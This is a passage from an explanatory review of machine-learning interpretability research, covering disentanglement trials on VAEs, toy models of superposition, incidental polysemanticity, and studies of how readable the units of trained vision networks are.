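| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 13% | 68% |

Locatello and colleagues conclude that random seeds and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, here the regularisation strength) seem to matter more than the method. This is true on average if the two are combined, with a share of 63% against 37% for the method. Strength alone added only 22 points, and that figure depends on the range of strengths tested. The seed had the largest share on five of the seven data sets, and a run with a lucky seed and a poor strength often beat one with an unlucky seed and a good strength.

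Unreliable training would matter less if researchers could pick out the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tested the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full objective and the dependence between coordinates, but none was consistently related to disentanglement. They also took the best setting from one seed and reused it with another. On the same data set and disentanglement score, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the score was different too.

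The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, added photographs of a robot arm, bringing the total to over 14,000 models, and found much the same. It also shows how much a result can depend on the choice of score. Two models trained on Shapes3D looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one coordinate at a time and inspected the images. The first had the higher mutual information gap (0.66 against 0.33), but the second scored higher on the decision-tree measure of disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77).

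Stronger regularisation generally made the sampled codes less correlated, as the methods' objectives encourage. However, it often made the means of the codes more correlated, most clearly for the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, and researchers use the means as the representation. Noise in the samples can hide a correlation between the means. Suppose two coordinates always have the same mean, which varies across inputs with a variance of 0.01, and each adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99. The samples then have a correlation of only 0.01, even though the means have a correlation of 1. DIP-VAE-I avoided the problem because it directly penalises correlations between the means.

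Locatello and colleagues also asked whether disentangled representations are more useful for later tasks. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples. On the dSprites variants, and to some extent on Shapes3D, most disentanglement scores correlated with accuracy. This may be partly because some scores also reflect how much information the representation contains. To test the common claim that disentanglement lets a classifier learn from less data, they divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Representations that were more disentangled did not reliably have a higher ratio.

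These tasks did not depend much on how the representation arranges its information. *A Sober Look* cites two earlier studies of tasks that do, in which disentanglement helped make predictions fairer and solve visual puzzles from few examples. None of these experiments tested whether people found the representations easier to understand. The trial also fixed the architecture and used only a few independent factors, so its results are mainly about the choice of objective.

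### How the encoder favours certain axes

Some VAEs disentangle the factors in their data, which would almost never happen if training favored no rotation of the codes over any other. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced this to a simplification in the encoder. If the encoder could produce any Gaussian distribution, rotating the codes and letting the decoder undo the rotation would leave the objective unchanged, because the prior is the same in every direction. But the standard encoder has a diagonal covariance matrix, so the noise in different coordinates is uncorrelated. It can add more noise along one axis than another, but it can't stretch the noise along a direction between them.

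The paper illustrates the effect with a linear decoder that turns a code (x, y) into three outputs, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in x adds 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 times its variance to the squared error, and noise in y adds 1² + 1² + 1² = 3 times its variance. The expected error from noise is therefore

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²

The KL term penalizes precision through −ln σ². To compare rotations under the same penalty, suppose that σₓ²σᵧ² = 1. The encoder then minimizes the error by being much more precise about x than about y, which gives 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the expected error becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², and its minimum is 2√(30.5 × 22.5) = 52.4. Both coordinates now affect the output by similar amounts, so the encoder can no longer reduce the error much by being more precise about one than the other.

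The error is lowest when the coordinates' effects on the output are perpendicular. Here the effects are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), which are not quite perpendicular, and a small further rotation would lower the error to 23.2. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising data, also picks perpendicular axes, starting with the one that captures the most variance. Rolínek and colleagues proved that training similarly pushes nonlinear decoders towards perpendicular effects near each input. Their proof isolates the part of the loss caused by noise and assumes that each coordinate is either very precise or unused. In their experiments, the approximation based on this assumption stayed within 3% of the true KL term for at least 90% of training.

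They tested the explanation by training β-VAEs whose encoders could produce correlated noise. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. On artificial data made by embedding a square in three dimensions, it fell from 0.99 to 0.71. This is good evidence that uncorrelated noise helps to align factors with coordinates, because the experiment changed only the form of the encoder's noise and adjusted the KL term to match.

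But principal axes are not always the factors people care about. If two factors have perpendicular and equally large effects on the image, this mechanism does not favor them over a rotated pair of axes. The best score on dSprites was only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Later work on the same data set suggests that some factors separate more easily than others. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, trained VAEs with an extra reward for high-entropy coordinates. Horizontal and vertical position tended to separate from the other factors, sometimes with several coordinates each, while shape and scale tended to merge into one coordinate. The reward may have encouraged this merging, because the combination has more entropy than either factor alone. Shi's method raised the FactorVAE score from 0.847 to 0.891, but scores varied so much between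 seeds in the larger trial that it would take many runs to confirm a gap of this size.

### Extra information in the data

The impossibility theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Additional structure in the data can rule out the rotated alternatives. Researchers studying nonlinear ICA have done this using the order of observations in time, several views of the same object, or an auxiliary variable, such as a label, that changes the distribution of the factors.

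A linear example shows why an auxiliary variable helps. Suppose the variable indicates which of two conditions each sample comes from, and two independent Gaussian factors both have variance 1 in the first condition but variances 4 and 1 in the second. In the first condition, a 45-degree rotation of the factors is undetectable. In the second, the rotated coordinates have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Only the original axes give independent coordinates in both conditions. The nonlinear proofs need stronger assumptions, but they also use changes in the distribution to rule out mixed representations.

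In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) used pairs of images that share some factors but not others, such as nearby frames of a video. In the example of coloured shapes, a red square and a blue square differ in only one of the original units but in both of the rotated ones. A model that must represent the difference within each pair by changing only one unit therefore cannot use the rotated units.

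Pairs of images that differ in only some factors are provably sufficient to separate the factors if the factors are continuous and independent, the images determine them through a smooth invertible function, and every pair differs in the same number of factors. That number must be known, but which factors changed need not be. With unlimited data, any model that satisfies these assumptions and reproduces the distribution of pairs must give each factor its own coordinate, though the order and scale of the coordinates remain arbitrary. The pairs must also be varied enough to isolate each factor, which is impossible if, for example, colour and shape always change together or stay the same together.

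Shu, Chen and colleagues had already developed a framework for deciding which kinds of partial supervision guarantee disentanglement, in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019). They considered labels for some of the factors, pairs that match on a factor, and pairs ranked by the value of a factor. The 2020 theorem requires less information, because no one has to record which factors the images share.

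The practical version of the paired method does not require knowing how many factors changed. It encodes both images and measures how much the two encoded distributions differ in each coordinate. If the difference in a coordinate is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences, the method treats that coordinate as shared and averages the two encodings in it. Training otherwise follows the β-VAE objective.

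Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs to 9,000 unsupervised models on five data sets. The adaptive models consistently had better disentanglement scores, even when the number of changed factors varied from pair to pair. They usually did best with β = 1, which removes the extra pressure that defines the β-VAE. They also did better when fewer factors changed. An older method that requires the changed factors as input did worse when it was given only one of several.

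Pairs also made it easier to pick out good runs without labels, because the models with the lowest reconstruction error on the pairs tended to be more useful for later tasks. One task was to recognise a property of objects after training on examples that all shared another property, such as learning shapes from red objects and then identifying the shapes of objects in other colours. Models with lower error also tended to make fairer predictions, and to do better on visual puzzles when there were few training examples.

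These results are more encouraging than those of the unsupervised trial. However, the researchers built the pairs by resampling known factors, so the data contained information about the factors even though the network never saw their values. In natural video, many factors can change at once, or the same few can always change together. The paper leaves tests on data with unknown factors to future work.

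### Correlated factors

Both large trials sampled the factors independently, but real properties are often correlated. Suppose size and brightness are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and are independent. Rescaled to variance 1, these two mixtures match the VAE's prior exactly. A code that held size and brightness separately would have a KL divergence from the prior of −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51. An objective that rewards independent coordinates therefore favours the mixtures over the true factors, and increasing β strengthens this bias.

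The tendency towards principal axes does not separate correlated factors. If size and brightness are positively correlated and have perpendicular and equally large effects on the image, the first principal component is their sum. Pairs of images that differ only in size contain the information needed to separate them, because changing size alone changes both the sum and the difference. But the theorem about pairs also assumes independent factors, so it does not guarantee that a network trained on such pairs would recover size and brightness.

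## Small networks with known features

The image data sets in the disentanglement trials had only a few factors, so a ten-coordinate code had room for all of them. A language model may need to represent far more features than a layer has dimensions, and nobody has a list of those features. If one of its units responds to both cats and cars, it is hard to tell whether the layer had too few dimensions, whether training happened to produce an awkward arrangement, or whether the unit responds to a single property that people have not recognised.

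Some researchers study small networks trained on artificial data. They choose the features, how often each occurs and how much each matters, so they can read every feature's direction from the weights without a sparse autoencoder or a human judge. Training takes little time, so they can change one property at a time and repeat each run.

### The toy model of superposition

The best known of these networks is the one that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022, which produced the pentagon described earlier. It copies a list of n feature values, x, through a hidden layer with only m dimensions:

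h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The same weights store the features and read them back. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Importance stands in for how much a feature helps with a real task. For example, a detector for floppy ears is very useful for telling dog breeds apart, while many other features barely affect the loss. Each feature is present with probability p, in which case its value is uniform between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is 0.

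Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference from other features. If xᵢ is 0, any positive interference produces a false reading, but the ReLU turns negative interference into zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it lowers the reading when the feature is present. Without the ReLU, negative interference is as harmful as positive interference, and a linear version of the model gains nothing by representing more features than it has dimensions.

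### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is easiest to see with two equally important features and a single hidden dimension.

The network can keep the first feature and ignore the second, with W = (1, 0). It then minimizes its error on the second feature by always outputting that feature's mean, p/2. The loss is the expected squared error, which equals the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4 (the mean square minus the squared mean).

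The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. If both are present, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. For example, values of 0.7 and 0.2 give outputs of 0.5 and 0, so both errors are 0.2. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

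At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 when the features share the dimension and 0.031 when only one feature is kept. At p = 0.9, the losses are 0.27 and 0.098, respectively. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, and sharing gives the lower loss when p is below that.

The shared solution depends on the ReLU. At p = 0.1, the solution leaves only about 5% of each feature's variance unexplained, and Shi and colleagues note that this fraction approaches zero as the features become rarer. A linear decoder that reads the same hidden value always leaves at least half unexplained.

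These formulas compare fixed solutions, and a trained network can do slightly better by adjusting its weights and bias. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with two features and one dimension, across a range of frequencies and importances. The trained networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, sharing the dimension between both features and dedicating it to one feature, much as the formulas predict.

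### Frequency and importance

The same pattern appeared in larger toy networks. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five dimensions on 20 features of decreasing importance. When the features were always present, the network gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and ignored the rest. As the features were made rarer, the network represented more of them, usually starting with pairs in opposite directions. The less important features began to share dimensions first. When the features were very rare, all of them overlapped.

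The features' relative importance matters because sharing causes errors in both. Suppose the first feature in the two-feature example is r times as important as the second. Sharing then beats ignoring the second feature only if r is below (4 − 5p)/(2p). At p = 0.1 this limit is 17.5, so sharing can be better even when the first feature is much more important. At p = 0.5 the limit is 1.5.

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues used

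Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1. Each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of a regular pentagon scores 2/5. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a similar quantity, called capacity, whose total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In its models, many features got either a whole dimension or none, depending on their importance.

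When Elhage and colleagues made all the features equally important and equally rare, the scores clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 2/3 for a triangle and 3/4 for a tetrahedron. They suspected that these shapes were at least partly a quirk of the toy model. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Spectral Superposition* that when the features in this model use up all the available capacity, each one settles into one of several mutually perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions could form a triangle in a plane and a pair pointing in opposite directions along the remaining axis, with no interference between the two groups. This explains the shapes in the toy model, but it is not evidence that they occur in large networks.

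### Correlated features

Some features, such as fur and ears, tend to appear in the same photographs, while others almost never occur together. The table shows how much this matters in the two-feature example. It gives the loss at p = 0.1 for the two solutions above and for a third, W = (1, 1)/√2, which stores only the sum of the features and outputs half of that sum for each feature.

| How the features occur | Opposite directions | Keep one | Store the sum |
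|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Independently | 0.0033 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Always together | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.0083 |

Features that never occur together can share a dimension without interfering with each other. For features that always occur together, merging them is the best of the three options and storing them in opposite directions is the worst.

Elhage and colleagues found the same tendencies in trained networks. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together became perpendicular if there were enough dimensions, and otherwise took adjacent directions. When dimensions were scarcer still, the network merged them. With three such pairs in two dimensions, none merged when p was below about 0.05, and all three did when p was above about 0.25. Merging hurts interpretability because the network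 no longer distinguishes the two features, so no method can recover them separately from that layer.

One network had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always occurred together. Features in the same set were nearly perpendicular to each other and overlapped only with features from the other set. If large networks behave the same way, a researcher who looks only at inputs of one kind might find little superposition among the features active on those inputs.

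### Words that help to reconstruct each other

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial correlations with those of real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each training example covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded which of the words appeared. The researchers trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to compress and reconstruct these lists.

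Interference often improved the reconstruction here, whereas in the earlier experiments it was mostly an error for the network to avoid or filter out. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" partly overlap, so when "December" is present, the reading for "Christmas" rises. This is useful because the two words often appear in the same passage. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel out.

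The word "Beatles" is a more extreme case. When it was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present. Related words made the reconstruction more accurate in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. The direction for "Beatles" therefore represents the combined evidence for the word more than the word itself, which would be easy to miss in a network whose features were unknown.

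The correlations also shaped the overall arrangement of the features. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. With 200 dimensions, related words, such as sports or personal names, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. This is likely because the arrangement based on correlations needs smaller weights. If 10,000 features each have a direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to 10,000, whereas those of a projection onto the 800 directions that capture the most variance add up to only 800.

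Language models also contain circles of months and clusters of related features, which the earlier toy experiments did not explain. But an orderly arrangement need not come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to state the compass direction from one US city to another, using pairs in which no two cities appeared together unusually often. The network still learned a map, and a linear readout of its representations of cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of held-out cities. Removing the directions that encoded the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%. The task produced the arrangement here, because coordinates are an efficient way to work out compass directions.

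Ivanov and colleagues draw a related distinction between features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together and features that share them because their relationship matters, such as the days of the week. Separating the first kind makes a network easier to understand, but splitting the days of the week into seven unrelated directions hides their order.

### Wider layers

In the toy model, the number of features a network represents is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions. If there are as many dimensions as features, the network can give each feature its own direction. In the experiments on text, the directions for the months became perpendicular as the layer widened. But perpendicular directions need not line up with units, because the toy model's hidden layer has no activation function and therefore no privileged basis unless the optimiser creates one.

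Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used a network with ReLU hidden units. They generated 512 features, each present in 1 of every 64 examples on average, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix. The network received those 64 numbers and had to recover the values of all 512 features. The input was therefore in superposition, but the hidden layer could be any width. It usually had 1,024 units, enough for every feature to have its own.

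To test a unit, they activated each feature alone at full strength. They then divided the unit's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all the features. A unit that responds with 0.8 to one feature, 0.2 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.8. They counted a unit as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Wider layers had more monosemantic units. The loss fell as the layer grew until there were about as many units as features. Beyond that, extra units mainly increased the number of monosemantic ones. The proportion of monosemantic units peaked at about one unit per feature, although Jermyn and colleagues suspect longer training would have raised it in the widest networks.

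Doubling the width from 512 hidden units to 1,024 doubles the computation, because every hidden unit has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights. The loss improves little or not at all. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing random connections before training, but even moderate removal raised the loss so much that a dense network did better for the same amount of computation.

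Rarer features made these networks more monosemantic, whereas in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues they led to more superposition. The results are compatible because the networks face different constraints. The layer in the earlier model is too narrow to give every feature its own dimension, and rare features can share dimensions with little interference. Here the hidden layer is wide enough, and rarity makes it easier to separate the features that were compressed together in the input. When about 128 features were active at once, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic units remained.

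### Equal loss, different units

Jermyn and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture and data could reach the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic units, depending on how they were trained. Higher learning rates (larger steps at each update) produced more of these units. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit, five had two, and the other four had units that were mostly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many units responded to a large share of the features, and the researchers could not work out what these units were doing.

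The monosemantic units had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias acts as a threshold that weak interference from other features doesn't reach, so the unit activates only when its own feature is fairly strong. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1 instead of near zero. On its own, this would stop training, because no unit would activate and the weights would receive no gradient. So they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until units began to activate, and switched off the decay for the second half of training.

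Starting the networks with a negative bias produced mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate tested, with about one monosemantic unit per feature. Their loss was slightly lower than that of the other networks when there were more units than features, but slightly higher with 256 to 512 units. A penalty on the size of the hidden activations (L1 regularisation) gave similar results at its best setting, but too strong a penalty harmed performance.

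Even the most interpretable networks kept some polysemantic units, and their number was always close to the number of input dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues were able to explain what these units do. Together, the units slightly raise the output for each feature in proportion to how strongly it appears in the input, which corrects for the monosemantic units' tendency to output zero for weak signals.

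The method is fragile because the biases must decay slowly relative to how fast the network learns. When the task was to recover the absolute values of features that could be negative, the networks needed slower decay or a higher learning rate as well as a negative starting bias. Very slow decay requires long training. On that task the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, so the polysemantic ones had got stuck in worse solutions.

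### Incidental polysemanticity

A network can also have polysemantic units just because of its random starting weights. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) calls this incidental polysemanticity and shows that it can occur even when the network has more than enough units to give each feature its own.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report, describes the mechanism in a network that resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues but has no biases and at least as many hidden units as features. Each training example has exactly one active feature, and the loss includes L1 regularisation of the hidden activations.

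Each feature starts with small random weights to all the units. Training to reconstruct the feature strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until one unit represents the feature, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

Two features may start with their largest weights on the same unit. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training moves at least one of them off that unit. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative, and the output ReLU separates them perfectly. Since the two features never occur together, sharing the unit doesn't increase the loss, so there is no training pressure to undo it.

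With m units, the chance that two given features favour the same unit is 1/m, and the chance that they also have opposite signs is 1/(2m). There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic units is roughly

(n²/2) × 1/(2m) = n²/(4m)

For 256 features and 256 units, the formula gives 64, a quarter of the layer. With 4,096 units, 16 times as many as there are features, it still gives 4. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula. To make such overlaps unlikely, a layer would need roughly n² units, or about 65,000 for 256 features. Adding width is therefore much less practical here than for superposition, which can be avoided with only as many units as features.

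The result may depend heavily on the assumption that features never occur together. A reader of the preliminary report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes co-occurred. The worked example supports part of this objection. The loss is p²/3 when two independent features share a unit and zero when they have separate units, so separating them lowers the loss whenever they can co-occur. But at p = 0.01 the difference is only 0.00003, which might be too small to undo an arrangement that formed early in training. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but argued that most unrelated features co-occur only very rarely.

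L1 regularisation appears to have opposite effects in the two studies, making units more monosemantic for Jermyn and colleagues but producing polysemantic units for Lecomte and colleagues. This difference depends partly on what the regularised network is compared with. Without the penalty, the hidden layer in Lecomte and colleagues' network would have no preferred axes, and nearly every unit would respond to many features. The penalty aligns features with units, leaving a minority of accidental overlaps. Their hidden units can also take negative values, so one unit can represent two features with opposite signs, which a unit with a ReLU cannot do.

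Lecomte and colleagues also identify noise in the units' activations as a possible cause of incidental polysemanticity. This relates to the dropout hypothesis mentioned earlier, which Bereska and Gavves attribute to Marshall and Kirchner (2024).

### Whether the loss or the training process is responsible

A unit can therefore be polysemantic for several reasons, which need different remedies. In a narrow layer with rare features, sharing dimensions lowers the loss, so a better optimiser would make superposition more likely. The remedy is a wider layer or a different objective. In the wide networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained to recover features, readable and unreadable solutions had the same loss, so changing the learning rate or starting bias could select the readable ones without hurting performance. On the absolute-value task, and perhaps in some cases of incidental polysemanticity,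 training gets stuck in a solution that is less readable and performs worse, so better training would improve both readability and performance.

Training can miss the best solution even in tiny networks. Elhage and colleagues studied networks that represent five equally important features in two dimensions. They found that a pentagon stops being the best arrangement when one feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others. The loss is then lower if the network ignores that feature and stores the other four as two opposite pairs. Gradient descent often failed to switch between these arrangements, so the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. A single run might have misled them about which arrangement was best.

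### How far the results extend to large networks

These experiments show that superposition and incidental polysemanticity can happen and why, but their numerical results do not carry over to large networks. The 4/7 threshold, for instance, assumes two equally important, independent features with uniform values. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their models.

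Most of these networks only copy or recover features, whereas the layers of a large network also compute new ones. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute absolute values while its features are in superposition. But according to Shi and colleagues, theoretical work by Adler and Shavit (2024) found that, for families of simple logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the results than to store them. The toy models may therefore overestimate how many features a layer of a given width can use.

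The training methods are also hard to transfer to other networks. Jermyn and colleagues chose their starting bias from the known scale of the inputs and frequency of the features. They reproduced the main results with GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models, but only by choosing the starting values more carefully. They gave up on another function, SoLU, because the networks behaved too differently. Lecomte and colleagues point out that large networks seldom use L1 regularisation, so another mechanism would have to concentrate each feature in one unit before the same accidents could occur.

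In a large network, researchers do not know how many features there are or how often they occur, so they cannot calculate whether a layer has enough room for them. Lecomte and colleagues leave open how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental. Comparing networks trained from different random seeds might help answer this. Overlaps caused by the starting weights should involve different features in each run, so if the same features kept sharing units across many seeds, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Correlations in the data could explain the repeated overlaps instead, since Elhage and colleagues found that they strongly influence which features share dimensions.

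## Comparisons of trained vision networks

Researchers can measure how readable a large network's units are and compare its scores with those of other networks, even without knowing its true features. Vision networks suit this approach because people can often see at a glance what a set of images has in common. The networks in this section date from roughly the decade after 2012, and most were trained on one of two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet or Places. ImageNet has 1.2 million pictures of 1,000 kinds of object. Places has pictures of scenes such as kitchens and coasts, sorted into 205 categories in the Places205 version and 365 in Places365.

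### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If so, counting readable units would be a poor way to compare networks, so this claim should be checked first.

Bau and colleagues tested whether all directions in a layer's activation space are equally interpretable, using the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones, and counted concept detectors with the overlap measure described earlier. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if all directions were equally interpretable. Partial rotations caused smaller falls.

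The rotation removes no information, because later layers can undo it, as in the example of coloured shapes. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365 and retrained the later layers from new random weights. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

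This is good evidence that training had aligned many features with AlexNet's units, even though the later layers didn't need the alignment.

### Depth, width and training images

Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several architectures. ResNet-152 had detectors for the largest number of distinct concepts, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet-161, which came second. Both papers suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable.

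However, the layers also differ in width. AlexNet's has 256 units, VGG-16's 512 and ResNet-152's 2,048. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of distinct concepts by the number of units, VGG ranked first, so the ranking by raw count doesn't show that a typical ResNet unit is easier to interpret than a typical VGG unit. They acknowledge that the raw count may favour large networks, but prefer it because it reflects the variety of concepts a network has learned.

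To study width more directly, Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. They also removed the large layers that normally follow it and connected each unit's average activation straight to the output. The new network was only half a percentage point less accurate on Places365 but had detectors for many more concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added detectors for few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that classifying scenes may not require more. The gain from the first widening fits the toy-model finding that wider layers have more room for separate features, but the simpler connection to the output could also have contributed.

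Networks trained on Places had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues point out that a scene contains many objects, so a network that classifies scenes may benefit from detecting them. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they changed an existing network's training images. When an AlexNet trained on ImageNet continued training on Places365, its number of distinct object detectors dipped and then rose. When an AlexNet trained on Places365 continued training on ImageNet, the number slowly fell.

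In each direction, slightly over half of the 256 units kept their concept. Of the 117 units that changed in the move to Places, 109 switched to a concept similar in shape, texture, colour or object type. One unit went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. New training data can therefore change what a unit detects without completely reorganising the layer.

The comparison may still be biased towards Places. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, but separate detectors for many breeds would count as only one concept, "dog". The labels in Broden, the reference collection, come largely from photographs of scenes, so they may better cover what a scene classifier learns than what an object classifier learns.

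### Training without labels

A self-supervised network learns from a task whose answers come from the data itself, such as putting the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. Zhou and colleagues examined networks trained on twelve such tasks. All but one of the networks used AlexNet or a similar architecture. They had many detectors for textures but relatively few for objects, and none had as many distinct detectors as an AlexNet trained on the Places365 labels.

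The concepts that units detected seemed to depend on what the task required. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. A network trained to predict the sounds accompanying video frames had some detectors for people and cars, both of which make noise. Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to caption photographs, and it developed many object detectors. Object detectors can therefore develop without class labels, although captions also name the objects in a picture.

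In these comparisons, the training data differed as well as the task, since several of the self-supervised networks learned from video. The self-supervised methods were also early, so the results may not apply to later ones.

### Retraining AlexNet with one change

The most controlled part of the study started with an AlexNet trained on Places205 and retrained it with one change at a time.

| Change | Accuracy | Effect on concept detectors |
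|---|---|---|
| New random seed (three runs) | about 50.0% | Similar number in every run |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation in every convolutional layer | 50.5% | Markedly fewer overall |

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across a batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and offset. Here it slightly improved accuracy but made the units harder to interpret. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, since three other seeds gave similar numbers of detectors, but only one run used batch normalisation.

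Bau and colleagues' intuition is that batch normalisation makes units less readable by "whitening" the activations. This would remove differences of scale between directions and make it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, giving a result like their random rotations. They did not test this, and one reason to doubt it is that full whitening also removes correlations between units. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, so it still treats the units' axes differently from rotated ones. Batch normalisation also doesn't always prevent readable units, because ResNet-152 uses it throughout and had the largest number of distinct detectors.

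The dropout result does not show whether dropout makes units polysemantic. AlexNet applies dropout only in its later, fully connected layers, but the researchers counted detectors in the last convolutional layer. Removing dropout also changed which concepts had detectors, so it's unclear whether the units became easier or harder to interpret overall.

When a network was trained on the 2.4 million images in Places205, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the dataset. A few units later switched to a different concept, including one that detected roads before it detected cars.

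### A human study of nine networks

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger networks and data sets make units easier for people to understand. More data might help because networks trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's, which could mean that they rely on more familiar features. Larger networks might help because they have more units and so may have less need for superposition.

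The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included wide and deep convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Two networks were versions of ResNet-50 and ViT trained with CLIP, a method for learning to match images to their captions, on 400 million images, compared with about a million in ImageNet.

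The researchers used the prediction task described earlier to collect more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and analysed the 76,000 that passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time on average for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and ViT, two of the newest designs, scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to these scores. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to interpret either. With synthetic reference images, scores tended to be lower for the more accurate networks.

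Small differences between networks could have been missed. In a pilot study, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15. An average over 84 units then has a standard error of 0.15/√84 = 0.016, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.023. Two networks would have to differ by about 5 percentage points to be told apart, and by more after correcting for the 36 possible pairs. Zimmermann and colleagues considered a difference of 10 points practically relevant, and their results are good evidence that scale doesn't give a benefit of that size within the range they tested. The largest vision transformer published by then had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B.

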